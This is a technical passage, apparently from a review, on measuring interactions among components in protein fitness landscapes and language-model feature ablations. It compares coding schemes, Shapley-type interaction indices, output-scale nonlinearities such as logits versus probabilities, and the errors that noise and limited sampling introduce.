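The coefficients still mean different things in the two codings. With a complete table, a ±1 coefficient has the same value whatever order the model stops at. In the 0/1 coding, the coefficient of component 3 in Greene's table is 3.75 when the model has only single effects, 13.75 when it also has pairs, and 13 when it also has the triple. Only 13 is the effect measured from 000. A 0/1 regression that leaves out higher orders generally does not return the reference-based terms, even though it uses the same formula. If data are missing, the ±1 coefficients also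 depend on where the model stops.

The equivalence applies to least-squares models but not to models built by subtraction from a reference state. A subtraction model that starts at 000 and adds the three single effects and three pair interactions reproduces seven of the eight responses exactly, but predicts 89 instead of 86 for the last. The least-squares pairwise model misses all eight by 0.375. With single effects only, the gap is much wider, with an R² of 0.75 for subtraction and 0.93 for least squares. Subtraction is also very sensitive to noise in a few measurements, and Dupic and his coauthors advise against it.

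Regularization also breaks the equivalence. Ridge regression and the lasso penalize large coefficients, and the same response has coefficients of different sizes in the two codings. For example, a response that is 1 only when two components are both on has a single coefficient of 1 in the 0/1 coding, but a constant and three other coefficients, all 1/4, in the ±1 coding. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared coefficients. Leaving out the constant, this sum is 1 in the first coding and 3/16 in the second, so ridge regression shrinks the two fits by different amounts. For the three-way XOR, the sums are 31 and 1/4.

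Dupic and his coauthors speculate that the 0/1 coding suits penalized fits of binding energies, because they think specific mutations interact only occasionally. The issue already arises for networks, where Kang and colleagues use ridge regression for some of the pairwise models in their comparisons. Too few measurements can cause a similar problem even without a penalty, because many sets of coefficients then fit the data equally well, and which one the software picks can depend on the coding.

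### Shapley-type interaction indices

Explanation tools often report interactions using an index from game theory. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both take a weighted average of a group's interaction over the states of the other components. The Banzhaf index weights all states equally, so it equals 2ᵏ times the Walsh coefficient. The Shapley index gives equal total weight to each possible number of other components that are on, and divides that weight equally among the states with that number.

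Both are special cases of a formula with an adjustable on-rate. If the other components are each on with probability p, the expected interaction of a group S is

sum over groups T containing S of p^(|T| − |S|) g(T)

For component 3 in Greene's table, this is 13 − 17p − 3p². Setting p to 0 gives the reference-based term, 13, and setting it to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, 3.75. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 3.5, which is also the score SHAP would assign. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) covers the case where p is not 1/2 and connects it to the best low-order approximation at that value of p.

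The Walsh expansion also shows what SHAP scores leave out. Kang and colleagues derive a formula for the Shapley value that, with "on" coded as +1, becomes

Shapley value of i = 2 × (sum over odd-sized groups R containing i of c(R)/|R|)

Pairwise terms don't affect the SHAP scores. Doubling the coefficient for the pair of components 1 and 3 in Greene's table, or reversing its sign, would leave all three scores unchanged. The product x₁x₃ is +1 both when all the components are on and when they are all off, and its contributions between those two states cancel.

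An index that reports only single effects and pairs must also handle the higher-order terms. Some indices fit a model that omits them. *Learning to Understand* (2024) describes the "Faith" indices as the best approximation of limited order under a chosen weighting of the combinations. Faith-Banzhaf weights the combinations equally, so its values are the coefficients of the 0/1 least-squares fit, such as the 13.75 above. Faith-Shap uses SHAP's weighting. Shapley–Taylor keeps the reference-based single effects and divides each higher-order term equally among the pairs it contains.

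The table shows each method's scores for the product of three inputs, which equals 1 when all three are on and 0 otherwise. Measured from the reference state, this response has no pair terms.

| Method | Each single effect | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
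| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

Every method except the first gives all three pairs a positive interaction score. A large pair score from one of these methods may therefore come partly or wholly from a higher-order interaction. As with SHAP's single scores, a correct total is weak evidence that the effects were assigned to the right orders, because three of the methods reach 1 by moving the three-way interaction into lower orders.

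These differences affect prediction. Kang and colleagues masked random words in film reviews of 8 to 15 words and used each index, with terms up to pairs, to predict a sentiment model's score. The average R² was 0.96 for Faith-Banzhaf, 0.93 for Faith-Shap and 0.72 for Shapley–Taylor. On a question-answering task with 8 to 15 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf scored 0.63 and Faith-Shap scored −19.14, far worse than always predicting the mean. The test favoured Faith-Banzhaf because both weight all masks equally, and some of the gap may also come from estimation error. A poor R² from a Shapley-type index is weak evidence against a pairwise description, because a better pairwise model of the same response may exist.

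*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses the three-way XOR to argue that a single signed number per pair is not enough. In the test, turning an input off replaces it with a random bit, and the response is how much the prediction's squared error falls. Knowing one or two inputs doesn't help, but knowing all three reduces the error from 1/2 to 0, so the only non-zero term is the three-way term, which is 1/2. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair a score of magnitude 1/4.

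They also state that Shapley–Taylor gives each pair zero. That is right if the index goes up to order three. If it stops at pairs, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formula gives each pair a third of the triple's value, or 1/6.

As a replacement, Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each component, based on how much it improves the prediction in different contexts. Uniqueness is its smallest gain in any context, redundancy is its gain on its own minus the smallest, and synergy is its largest gain minus its gain on its own. Each input of a three-way XOR gets 0, 0 and 1/2, which correctly shows that it is useful only with the others. But the inputs of a two-way XOR get the same values, so the three numbers don't distinguish a pair interaction from a triple.

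### Interactions from gradients

Integrated Hessians, the last method in the table, uses derivatives instead of on/off combinations. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves all the inputs along a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. An input's score is the average slope of the response with respect to that input along the line, multiplied by the distance the input moved. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) applies Integrated Gradients again, this time to these scores, to measure how much one input contributes to another's importance. The resulting pair scores depend on second derivatives along the path, and together with the main effects they add up to the total change in the response.

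Many networks use the ReLU function, which has two straight pieces. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined, so Janizek and colleagues first replace it with a smooth approximation. Their method is useful when there are many inputs, because it computes all the pair scores without a separate test for each pair. In their timing test with 500 inputs, they estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have taken about 1,000 hours.

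However, the scores also depend on the response at input values between off and on. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ are equal whenever each input is 0 (off) or 1 (on), so they have identical interactions in every expansion above. By Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formula, Integrated Hessians gives half of the first function's value to the pair and a quarter to each input. For the second function, it gives 98% to x₁ alone and 2% to the pair. These scores may reasonably describe how the response grows along the path, but they cannot be used to check whether a pairwise model predicts the response to on/off combinations.

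### Two meanings of "order"

Some papers use "order" for something other than the number of interacting components. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) always measure the interaction of a pair, and the order m is the number of other components that are on while they measure it. They average the pair's interaction over all sets of m other components. In Greene's table, components 1 and 3 have an interaction of −18 at m = 0 and −21 at m = 1. Averaging over all values of m gives the Shapley interaction index.

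The two meanings of "order" lead to very different descriptions of the same response. If a response contains only single effects and pairs, each pair has the same interaction in every context. Deng and colleagues would then say that the pair has interactions of every order from 0 to n − 2, all equally strong. If a pair's interaction changes with m, some interaction involves three or more components, but the m at which it changes isn't the number of components involved.

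Their main finding is that interaction strength is high when m is below about a tenth of the components or above about nine tenths, and lower in between. They found this U shape in image, language, point-cloud and tabular models. Because "order" doesn't have its usual sense here, the result doesn't show that networks have many pair interactions, few among a moderate number of components, and many among nearly all of them.

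Averaging may also cause part of the dip. The strength measure averages over contexts before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative interactions can cancel. There are many more contexts to cancel across at middle sizes. With 20 components, a pair has one context of size 0 and one of size 18, but 48,620 of size 9. Deng and colleagues attribute the dip to a similar cancellation during training, where inconsistent gradients from many contexts leave the network with a weak learning signal.

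### More than two states

A site in a protein can hold any of 20 amino acids, and a word in a prompt can be present, masked or replaced by a synonym. *Multiallelic Walsh transforms* (Greene, 2023) extends the expansion to components with any number of states. A component with t states has t − 1 single effects, so a pair of them has (t − 1)² interaction terms and a triple has (t − 1)³. With 20 amino acids, one pair of sites has 361 terms and one triple has 6,859.

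Greene gives two versions of the transform. The first measures the effect of a state as its difference from the average of the alternatives, and the second as its difference from an anchor state. Both average over the states of the other components. With three or more states, terms of the same order can be correlated, so the sum of their individual squares no longer gives the variance for that order. Terms of different orders are still uncorrelated when all combinations count equally, and both versions assign the same part of the response to each order. The variance shares of single effects, pairs and triples are therefore still well defined, although the shares of individual terms within an order are not.

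## Choosing the output scale: when a curve looks like an interaction

The shares in the previous section depend on which number the tester records for each combination. One run of a language model can yield a raw score, a probability or a loss, and a response that is perfectly additive on one of these scales can show large interactions on another. Multiplying every response by a constant, or adding a constant to every response, doesn't change the shares, as Ma and colleagues note for their residuals. The shares can change when one scale is a nonlinear function of another.

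A *global nonlinearity* is a single curve φ that turns an underlying sum of effects s into the measured response:

y = φ(s)

All the components affect y through the same curve, so each one's effect depends on how far the others have already moved s along it. The components then seem to interact even if no two are specifically connected. Geneticists call this global or nonspecific epistasis, and call interactions between particular mutations specific or idiosyncratic epistasis.

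### An additive score and its probability

Suppose three components each add 4 to a score that starts at −6. The score is −6, −2, 2 or 6, depending on how many components are on, and there is no interaction. The logistic function converts the score to a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The four probabilities are 0.002, 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998. The first component to turn on raises the probability by 0.117, the second by 0.762 and the third by 0.117.

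With the third component off, the other two have a pair interaction of +0.645. With it on, their interaction is −0.645. These average to zero, so pairs account for none of the variance on the probability scale. Single effects account for 85% and the triple for 15%. A tester who added all the pair terms would see no improvement in fit and might conclude that the system contains a three-way mechanism. But the best pairwise model predicts impossible probabilities (−0.16 with all three components off and 1.16 with all three on), which hints at a different explanation.

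The split also depends on where the score starts:

| Starting score | Probability with 0, 1, 2 and 3 on | Single effects | Pairs | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002, 0.119, 0.881, 0.998 | 84.8% | 0% | 15.2% |
| −10 | 0.00005, 0.002, 0.119, 0.881 | 59.8% | 34.6% | 5.6% |
| −14 | 0.0000008, 0.00005, 0.002, 0.119 | 45.4% | 41.8% | 12.8% |

Each component adds exactly 4 in every row. In the first row the pair terms cancel because the scores are centred on the steepest point of the curve. In the last row the probability stays near zero until all three components are on, and the shares are close to the 43%, 43% and 14% that a strict three-way requirement would give.

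### Fitting a curve to protein data

With perfect measurements, the inverse function log(p/(1 − p)) would recover the additive score exactly. Real measurements contain noise, which the inverse magnifies when p is near 0 or 1. An error of 0.001 in p shifts the score by 0.004 when p is 0.5, but by about 0.4 when p is 0.0025.

For this reason among others, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, fit the curve and the effects together. Their curve is a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers, the lowest and highest possible responses L and U:

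y = L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−s))

Here s can contain single effects only, or pairs and triples as well. An older method, used in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, first fits single effects on the original scale, then estimates the curve from the pattern of errors and uses it to straighten the data. Park and colleagues object that the first step already assumes there is no curve, so the method cannot recover the true one.

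They reanalysed 20 protein datasets with and without the sigmoid. Adding the sigmoid raised the median held-out R² from 0.59 to 0.92 for models with single effects only, from 0.87 to 0.96 for models with pairs, and from 0.95 to 0.98 for models with triples. The sigmoid, which has two parameters, therefore improved the single-effects model more than adding all the pair terms did.

The most extreme case is the CR9114-B dataset, which records how strongly 65,536 versions of an antibody bind a protein from influenza B. About 99.9% of the versions are at the detection floor. A straight-line model can't describe that pattern, so single effects alone gave an R² of 1%. Adding the sigmoid raised it to 97%. But only 81 versions bind detectably, too few to split into fitting and test sets, so Park and colleagues held out repeat measurements instead. The 97% is therefore not evidence that the model can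 predict versions it wasn't fitted to.

In CH65-MA90, another antibody dataset of the same size, almost every variant falls within the measurable range, and the sigmoid made little difference. Across the 20 datasets, the sigmoid's improvement to the single-effects model correlated at −0.93 with the fraction of variants within the range. This is good evidence that floors and ceilings produce most of the curvature, but it doesn't show whether a floor is a limit of the instrument or a property of the protein.

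### Interactions that imitate a curve

A better fit does not prove that the curve is real. In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic and his coauthors simulated 12 mutations with single effects, four pair interactions of −1 each, and no curve. When they plotted the responses against the predictions of a single-effects model, the points still bent noticeably, and a reader could have mistaken the bend for an effect of the measuring instrument.

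The bend appears because the four interactions share the same four mutations. No interaction is active with fewer than two of these mutations present. The average penalty is 0.67 with two mutations, 2 with three, and 4 with all four. The penalty grows faster than the number of mutations, much as it would if a smooth curve were flattening the response. Fitting a sigmoid here would hide four real interactions and distort the single effects.

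Dupic and his coauthors also note that many of the 20 datasets already record a binding energy, which biochemists expect to be additive. Park and colleagues reply that instruments for measuring energies also have a limited range. Dupic and his coauthors doubt that this limit matters much for their own antibody data, because the strongest binding lies well inside the range and the pile-ups of very weak or very strong binders often correspond to particular mutations. In an earlier analysis, they had fitted interactions with and without a logistic transformation, and the best model's interaction order differed by at most one.

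Their third objection is that a biologically important many-way interaction can leave most combinations at the floor. This happens when several mutations have no detectable effect alone but produce binding together.

The two readings are close for CR9114-H3, which measures the same antibody's binding to a different influenza protein. In Park and colleagues' model, the average version has a score of −7.8, which corresponds to 0.04% bound. At three key sites, the favourable amino acid raises the score by 2.1 to 2.6 above this average. Each site has only two options, so the unfavourable one lowers the score by the same amount, and switching from it to the favourable one adds 4.2 to 5.2. With all three favourable and the other sites at their average, 36% is bound. This matches the last row of the table above. Park and colleagues describe these data as additive, with virtually no specific interaction,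 and say that a version needs all three favourable amino acids to bind measurably. Dupic and colleagues treat mutations like these as essential for binding and leave them out of the interaction model.

To test whether fitting a sigmoid hides real interactions, Park and colleagues simulated proteins with only third-order effects and applied a sigmoid to the result. Models with single and pairwise effects explained none of the variance, even when they included a sigmoid, while the model with third-order effects explained all of it. In a second simulation, they used the interactions from a real dataset and applied no sigmoid. The fitted floor and ceiling lay far outside the range of the predictions, so the fitted sigmoid was nearly straight over that range and did not change the share of variance explained by each order of effect.

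Both results are reassuring, but neither covers a response that requires all three components. When all the effects are third-order, single effects and pairs average to zero. The low-order part of the score is then constant, and so is any curve applied to it. By contrast, a response that is 1 when all three components are on and 0 otherwise has large average single effects. An additive score that starts at −50 and gains 20 for each component that is on, passed through the logistic function, matches this response to within 0.0001 in all eight combinations. A sigmoid can therefore closely reproduce this kind of three-way interaction without any interaction terms in the score.

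The two descriptions give different predictions outside the tested set. A strong fourth component can make up for a missing one if the score is additive below the floor, but nothing can if the requirement is strict.

### Working with a floor

Dupic and his coauthors prefer to measure the instrument's curve directly and use that. If this is impossible but the limits are known, they recommend *censored regression*, also called a Tobit model. An ordinary fit treats a reading at the floor as an exact value and penalizes any prediction below it. Censored regression takes such a reading to mean only that the true value is at or below the floor, so it barely penalizes a prediction well below the floor and penalizes one above it as usual. Readings inside the range keep their original scale.

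This keeps bad data from distorting the fit to good data, but it cannot reveal what happens below the floor. Additive scores of −5, −3, −1 and 1 with a floor at 0 give the same readings as a strict three-way requirement, and only a more sensitive measurement would distinguish the two.

Dupic and his coauthors advise checking four things before applying any transformation: whether effects on the response should be additive, whether the readings fall within the instrument's range, whether a specific interaction explains the bend, and whether the transformed data need a simpler model. A rising R² makes the third check the easiest to skip.

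### Logits, probabilities and losses

Network researchers have an advantage here because they can often read the score before the curve transforms it. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If only two answers are possible, the probability of one is the logistic function of the difference between their logits. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

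The table shows the example that starts at −6 on each of these scales. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if its probability is above one half.

| Response | 0 on | 1 on | 2 on | 3 on | Single effects | Pairs | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Loss | 6.002 | 2.127 | 0.127 | 0.002 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
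| Perplexity | 404 | 8.4 | 1.14 | 1.002 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Correct or not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |

If two teams ran the same test on the same network, the team that recorded probabilities would find three-way interactions but no pairwise ones, and the team that recorded losses would find the reverse. Reversing all three switches turns s into −s and p into 1 − p. This changes the sign of p − 1/2, so p can contain only single effects and triples, because only odd-order terms change sign. The loss equals −s/2, which contributes only single effects, plus a part that is the same for s and −s, which contributes pairs but no triples.

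For most behaviours, Ma and colleagues record the difference between two logits. For factual recall they record the logit of a single token, which is slightly different because raising every logit equally increases it without changing any probability. On these scales, the median share of variation that single effects don't explain is between 0.015 and 0.082 in their 18 main settings.

They also ran an experiment that measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions, where single effects miss 0.64. The change of scale may explain part of the gap, because accuracy puts a hard threshold on every question. But the intervention also changed, because this experiment adds 16 directions at 16 different layers instead of subtracting features from one layer. Recording the logit margins from the same runs would show how much of the 0.64 comes from the threshold.

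Additivity on the logit scale also appears outside SAE features. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) reports that when small, irrelevant details of a prompt shift a model's choice between two answers, their effects approximately add on the log-odds scale, which for two answers is the logit difference. Across 16 models, the additive fit had a median held-out R² of about 0.75, ranging from roughly 0.3 to 0.99, so moving to log-odds does not make everything additive.

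The researchers could not read the log-odds directly from models that reason before answering, because the answer depends on the reasoning the model happens to produce. They instead sampled answers and fitted a logistic regression, which passes an additive score through a fixed curve. Sampling brings back the floor at low probabilities, since a hundred samples will rarely distinguish a probability of 0.002 from one of 0.00005.

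Changing the scale can also reorder single-component scores. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used Integrated Gradients to rank the tokens of 120 questions by their influence on a model's answers. Nguyen kept the model, prompts and target tokens the same and changed only the output scale. The correlation between rankings was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

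The last figure reflects how Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path from a blank input to the real one. At any one input, a probability and its logarithm give the same ranking, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability. Over the whole path, that multiplication gives most weight to the stretch where the answer is already likely, so the rankings can differ. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, since the method's scores on this model often failed to add up to the total change in the response. The median gap was 47% even at 200 steps along the path.

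### Curves inside the network

Recording logits avoids the curve introduced by the final softmax, but not the curves introduced earlier in the network. Attention has its own softmax, so a token that already receives nearly all of a head's attention gains little from a further increase in its score. Normalization layers rescale each activation to a standard size, which makes every contribution smaller when the others are large.

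Suppose the activation starts with length 4, perpendicular to the direction the next layer reads, and two components each add 3 along that direction. After the activation is divided by its length, the layer reads 0 with neither component, 3/5 = 0.60 with one, and 6/√52 = 0.83 with both, so the second component adds only 0.23. The nonlinearity is still global, because the reading depends only on the sum of the two contributions.

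A third component of length 3, at right angles to everything else, doesn't change the reading on its own. With one of the others on, it lowers the reading from 0.60 to 0.51. If that other component pointed the opposite way, adding the third would raise the reading from −0.60 to −0.51. No single output curve can remove this dependence on the other component. A poor curve fit therefore doesn't prove that the pair has a dedicated circuit, since ordinary normalization can produce the same result.

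### Testing whether a conclusion survives

The simplest check is to see whether a component's effect changes sign between contexts. *Free energy perturbations in enzyme kinetic models reveal cryptic epistasis* distinguishes magnitude epistasis, which strengthens or weakens a mutation's effect, from epistasis that reverses it. An always-increasing curve preserves the order of the responses, so a component that raises the response in one context and lowers it in another will do so on every such scale, and none of these scales can make the effects additive. The effect changes sign in both the film-review example with "never" and "fails" and the PDZ mutation G330T.

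If each component always moves the response in the same direction, whether or not the other is present, some increasing curve makes the pair's four measurements additive. A single such pair therefore can't show whether its interaction comes only from the choice of output scale. The two DNABERT-2 rows described earlier had a huge interaction in the loss. Removing them separately multiplies the perplexity by 1.02 and 1.01, and removing both multiplies it by 7.69, so the interaction is huge on that scale too. A curve could still remove it, but only by treating a loss increase of 2.04 as barely larger than one of 0.02. The same curve would also have to make the effects of every other row additive, which a tester can check.

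With 16 components, a model with single effects and a sigmoid has 19 parameters, while a pairwise model without the sigmoid has 137. If the sigmoid model predicts held-out combinations about as well as the pairwise model, most of the apparent pair structure may be a global nonlinearity. To rule out the kind of imitation that Dupic and his coauthors simulated, the tester can pick combinations that have the same predicted score but differ in whether a suspected pair is on. Their responses should be equal if the curve is the only nonlinearity, and should differ if the pair has a specific interaction.

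When the logits are available, it is also easy to see differences that a floor hides in the probabilities. In the example that starts at −14, the logit difference rises in equal steps, from −14 to −10, −6 and −2. A strict requirement for every component, with the same endpoints, would give −14, −14, −14 and −2. The probabilities would look nearly alike because both would stay below 0.003 until the last component came on.

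A tester who saves the logits for every combination can compute the other scales without running the network again. Neither Nguyen's comparison nor Ma and colleagues' two experiments give the shares of single effects, pairs and triples for one set of runs on two scales, so it is still unclear how far published results on interaction order depend on the choice of logits.

If the scales disagree, one option is to fit the simpler model in logits and convert its predictions to probabilities, but the converted predictions need a new accuracy check. An error of 1 in the logit difference changes a probability of 0.5 to 0.73 and a probability of 0.0025 to 0.0067. The second change hardly affects R² on the probability scale but nearly triples the expected number of failures.

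## Estimating interactions from limited and noisy measurements

A complete table of exact responses determines every interaction on the chosen scale, but researchers rarely have one. Protein measurements contain noise, and network studies usually sample only a small fraction of the combinations. Both problems produce errors that can be mistaken for interactions, and both are worse for higher-order interactions.

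### How noise enters each term

Suppose each measurement has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Subtracting one measurement from another adds the variances of their errors. A pair interaction found by subtraction combines four measurements, so its error has a standard deviation of √4 × σ, or 2σ. A reference-based term of order k combines 2ᵏ measurements, so its error has a standard deviation of 2^(k/2) × σ.

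A Walsh coefficient also adds and subtracts measurements, but with n components it uses all 2ⁿ of them and divides by 2ⁿ. Its error is therefore σ/2^(n/2), or σ/256 for 16 components. Comparing this error directly with that of subtraction slightly overstates the Walsh coefficient's advantage, because a coefficient of order k is 2ᵏ times smaller than the average interaction it describes. The last column of the table corrects for this difference in scale.

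| Order | Interaction by subtraction from one state | Walsh coefficient, 16 components | Average interaction, 16 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4σ | 0.004σ | 0.008σ |
| 2 | 2σ | 0.004σ | 0.016σ |
| 3 | 2.8σ | 0.004σ | 0.031σ |
| 5 | 5.7σ | 0.004σ | 0.125σ |
| 16 | 256σ | 0.004σ | 256σ |

At order 16, the two kinds of interaction have the same error because there are no other components to average over. In the PDZ example with three mutations, an error of 0.2 kcal/mol in each energy would give the third-order interaction of 1.66 kcal/mol an error of 0.57 kcal/mol.

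Averaging reduces error less when there are few components with many states each. For n sites with q possible amino acids each, Park and colleagues give the error variance of an averaged effect of order k as σ² × (q − 1)ᵏ/qⁿ, where σ² is the error variance of a single measurement. With three sites and 20 amino acids, the standard error is 0.21σ for a pairwise effect but 0.93σ for a three-way effect, which is hardly better than a single measurement.

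A network returns the same logits every time it runs on the same input, apart from rounding, so σ is close to zero. Limited sampling still causes errors, because the effects a fitted model leaves out vary from one combination to the next and distort the estimated coefficients just as noise would.

### What least squares rescues

Errors from subtraction also accumulate in predictions. A pairwise model of 16 components uses measurements of the state with every component off, the 16 single changes and the 120 double changes. To predict the response with every component on, the model adds the 120 double measurements, subtracts each single measurement 14 times and adds the starting measurement 105 times. The prediction has an error of about 120σ, even if the response contains no higher-order interactions.

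A least-squares fit of the same pairwise formula to the complete table gives every prediction an error of only 0.046σ. The error is the same under the 0/1 and ±1 codings because they make identical predictions.

The coefficients are less fortunate. In the 0/1 coding, the coefficient of component i is its effect with all the other components off. For a pairwise model,

gᵢ = 2 × (cᵢ − sum of the 15 pair coefficients cᵢⱼ)

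This expression combines 16 Walsh coefficients, each with its own error of σ/256, so gᵢ has an error of 0.03σ. Including triples adds 105 coefficients and raises the error to 0.09σ. The error is 0.34σ with interactions up to order five and 1.41σ in the complete model, the same as for plain subtraction. The average effect has an error of 0.008σ in all of these models. As *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* explains, the two codings spread the same error differently across their coefficients. The errors of the 0/1 coefficients largely cancel in a prediction, but a coefficient read by itself keeps its full error.

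Fitting only up to pairwise terms keeps the estimate of gᵢ precise, but if there are higher-order interactions, it no longer estimates the effect measured from the all-off state. To learn what happens when two particular features are removed from a normal prompt, it is better to run all four combinations of keeping or removing each one. If the logits are exact, these runs give the interaction without any fitting.

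### Combinations nobody measured

Measuring every single and double change from one starting state gives exactly as many measurements as a pairwise model has coefficients. The model therefore fits them perfectly however large the third-order interactions are, so the fit doesn't test the model. Park and colleagues built subtraction models of orders one, two and three for their 20 protein datasets, then used them to predict variants with more mutations. The median R² was below 0.2 at every order, even with a fitted sigmoid. Noise and real higher-order interactions both contribute to this failure. Missing data is also a problem for subtraction, because without one double mutant it is impossible to calculate any term that contains that pair, which is a quarter of all the terms.

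A random sample is usually better, provided the components actually vary at random. Suppose the response is x₁x₂x₃, a pure third-order interaction, where each xᵢ is +1 if component i is on and −1 if it is off. If component 3 is on in every sampled combination, the response equals x₁x₂, and a pairwise model fits the sample perfectly with a pair coefficient of 1, although the true coefficient is 0. If each component is instead on half the time, independently of the others, the triple product has no systematic correlation with any single or pair effect, so leaving it out makes the estimated coefficients noisier but does not bias them.

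Otwinowski and Plotkin (2014), in *Inferring fitness landscapes by regression produces biased estimates of epistasis*, point out that a model's predictions can be biased even when its coefficients are not. They simulated responses that depend on 20 components and fitted pairwise models with 211 coefficients to 5,000 random combinations. The models underestimated high responses and overestimated low ones, and the bias grew with the share of variation due to three-way interactions. On average, the predicted distance from the mean is about R² times the true distance. With an R² of 0.9, a response three standard deviations above the mean is predicted, on average, to be 2.7 standard deviations above it. This bias is visible when errors are plotted against true values, but not when they are plotted against predicted values.

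They also simulated populations evolving under selection and sampled variants from them. Pairwise models fitted to these samples often had a higher cross-validated R² than models fitted to random variants, but their predictions were worse for variants one or two mutations away from the sample and much worse for random ones. Cross-validation, which scores a model on data held out from fitting, detects overfitting. But the held-out data come from the same source as the fitted data, so a high score is no evidence about other kinds of combination. A network test that removes at most two features at a time has the same limitation when used to predict the effect of removing ten.

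When there are too few measurements for ordinary least squares, researchers usually penalize large coefficients. The penalty pulls predictions towards the mean in the ±1 coding and towards the reference state's response in the 0/1 coding. In a simulation with no interactions beyond pairs, Otwinowski and Plotkin found a clear bias with 150 samples and none with 250. Adding triples to the model does not always help, because fitting its 1,351 coefficients to 800 samples requires a penalty that brings back some of the bias. When only a few interactions were present, they removed nearly all the bias by choosing terms with the lasso and refitting them without a penalty, but this did not improve the overall R².

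A more flexible model also needs a lot of data. In simulations for Arcadia Science's *Epistasis and deep learning in quantitative genetics* (2025), a neural network began to capture interactions between genetic sites once the number of samples reached about 20% of the number of possible pairs. It captured most of them only when samples outnumbered pairs. For the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 SAE features, 20% would be about 27 million measurements. However, every site in these simulations affected the trait. Methods that search for a few large interactions can work with far fewer measurements.

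### Samples wasted at a floor

Park and colleagues also counted how many randomly chosen variants a model needs to reach an R² of 0.9 on the rest. A model needed about 16,000 variants for CR9114-B and 99 for CH65-MA90, the two equally large antibody tables compared earlier.

The difference is due to the detection floor. Only 81 variants in CR9114-B are above it, so a random sample of 99 has about a 12% chance of including even one, and a sample of 16,000 includes about 20. The other variants all have nearly the same measured value. Complexity is not the cause, since ten single effects are enough to explain 90% of the variation in CR9114-B once the model includes a sigmoid. Across the 17 larger datasets, the sample needed ranged from 0.2% to 25% of the table, with a median of 5%. Its size correlated much more strongly with the fraction of variants within the measurable range (−0.92) than with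 the number of terms needed to explain the data (0.62).

If most combinations break a network's behaviour even on the logit scale, the tester can leave each component on more often, though this changes the variance shares. For proteins, Park and colleagues suggest measuring the effects of single and double changes to several very different functional proteins, but they have not tested how well this works.

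### A fitting budget worked through

Ma and colleagues tested whether 256 combinations are enough to estimate a pairwise model's 137 coefficients by repeating the fit with fewer combinations and the same test set. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the held-out residual divided by the factor by which fitting error should inflate it.

| Combinations fitted | Condition number | Held-out pairwise residual | Settings where pairs improved the ranking | Residual corrected for fitting error |
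|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 580 | 0.0307 | 9 of 18 | 0.0042 |
| 192 | 134 | 0.0152 | 17 of 18 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 65 | 0.0110 | 18 of 18 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 41 | 0.0092 | 18 of 18 | 0.0042 |

The condition number compares the mixture of coefficients that the sample determines best with the one it determines worst. It is 1 for a complete table. At 580, the worst-determined mixture has 580 times the error variance of the best. For a random sample, the expected value is roughly

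((1 + √r)/(1 − √r))²

where r is the number of coefficients divided by the number of samples. With 137 coefficients and 256 samples this gives 42, so the 41 in the table reflects the size of the sample and not some peculiarity of the features.

The correction in the last column uses a standard approximation for least squares on random samples. With n fitted combinations and 137 coefficients, the held-out error is about (n − 1)/(n − 138) times the variation beyond pairs. This factor is 7.2 for 160 combinations and 2.2 for 256. The corrected residual barely changes from row to row, which suggests that almost all of the fall from 0.0307 to 0.0092 came from lower fitting error. The corrected values also suggest that interactions above pairs account for about 0.4% of the variation, less than half the final uncorrected residual. That estimate is rough because it treats the leftover interactions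 as independent noise and uses figures that combine all 18 settings.

Fitting error hurts the pairwise model far more than the single-effects model, which has only 17 coefficients. By the same approximation, pairs must account for about 85% of what single effects miss before the held-out error improves with 160 combinations, and about half with 256. This is probably why a team that stopped at 160 would have found that pairs helped in only nine settings.

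Increasing the number of combinations from 224 to 256 still changed the second-order residual by about 21%, while the ranking accuracy changed by 0.14%. Drawing new sets of combinations for the same prompts typically changed the residual by 18% and the ranking accuracy by 0.16%. Ma and colleagues therefore rely on the comparison between models and do not treat the residual as a precise estimate.

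Ma and colleagues' 384 combinations per prompt are too few to estimate the 697 coefficients of a full third-order model. As a partial check, they replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 of the 560 triples, chosen at random. The pairwise model ranked held-out combinations better than the typical replacement model in all 18 settings. This shows that its advantage does not come just from having more coefficients. But each replacement leaves out about four fifths of the triples, so the check doesn't show how much all 560 could explain together.

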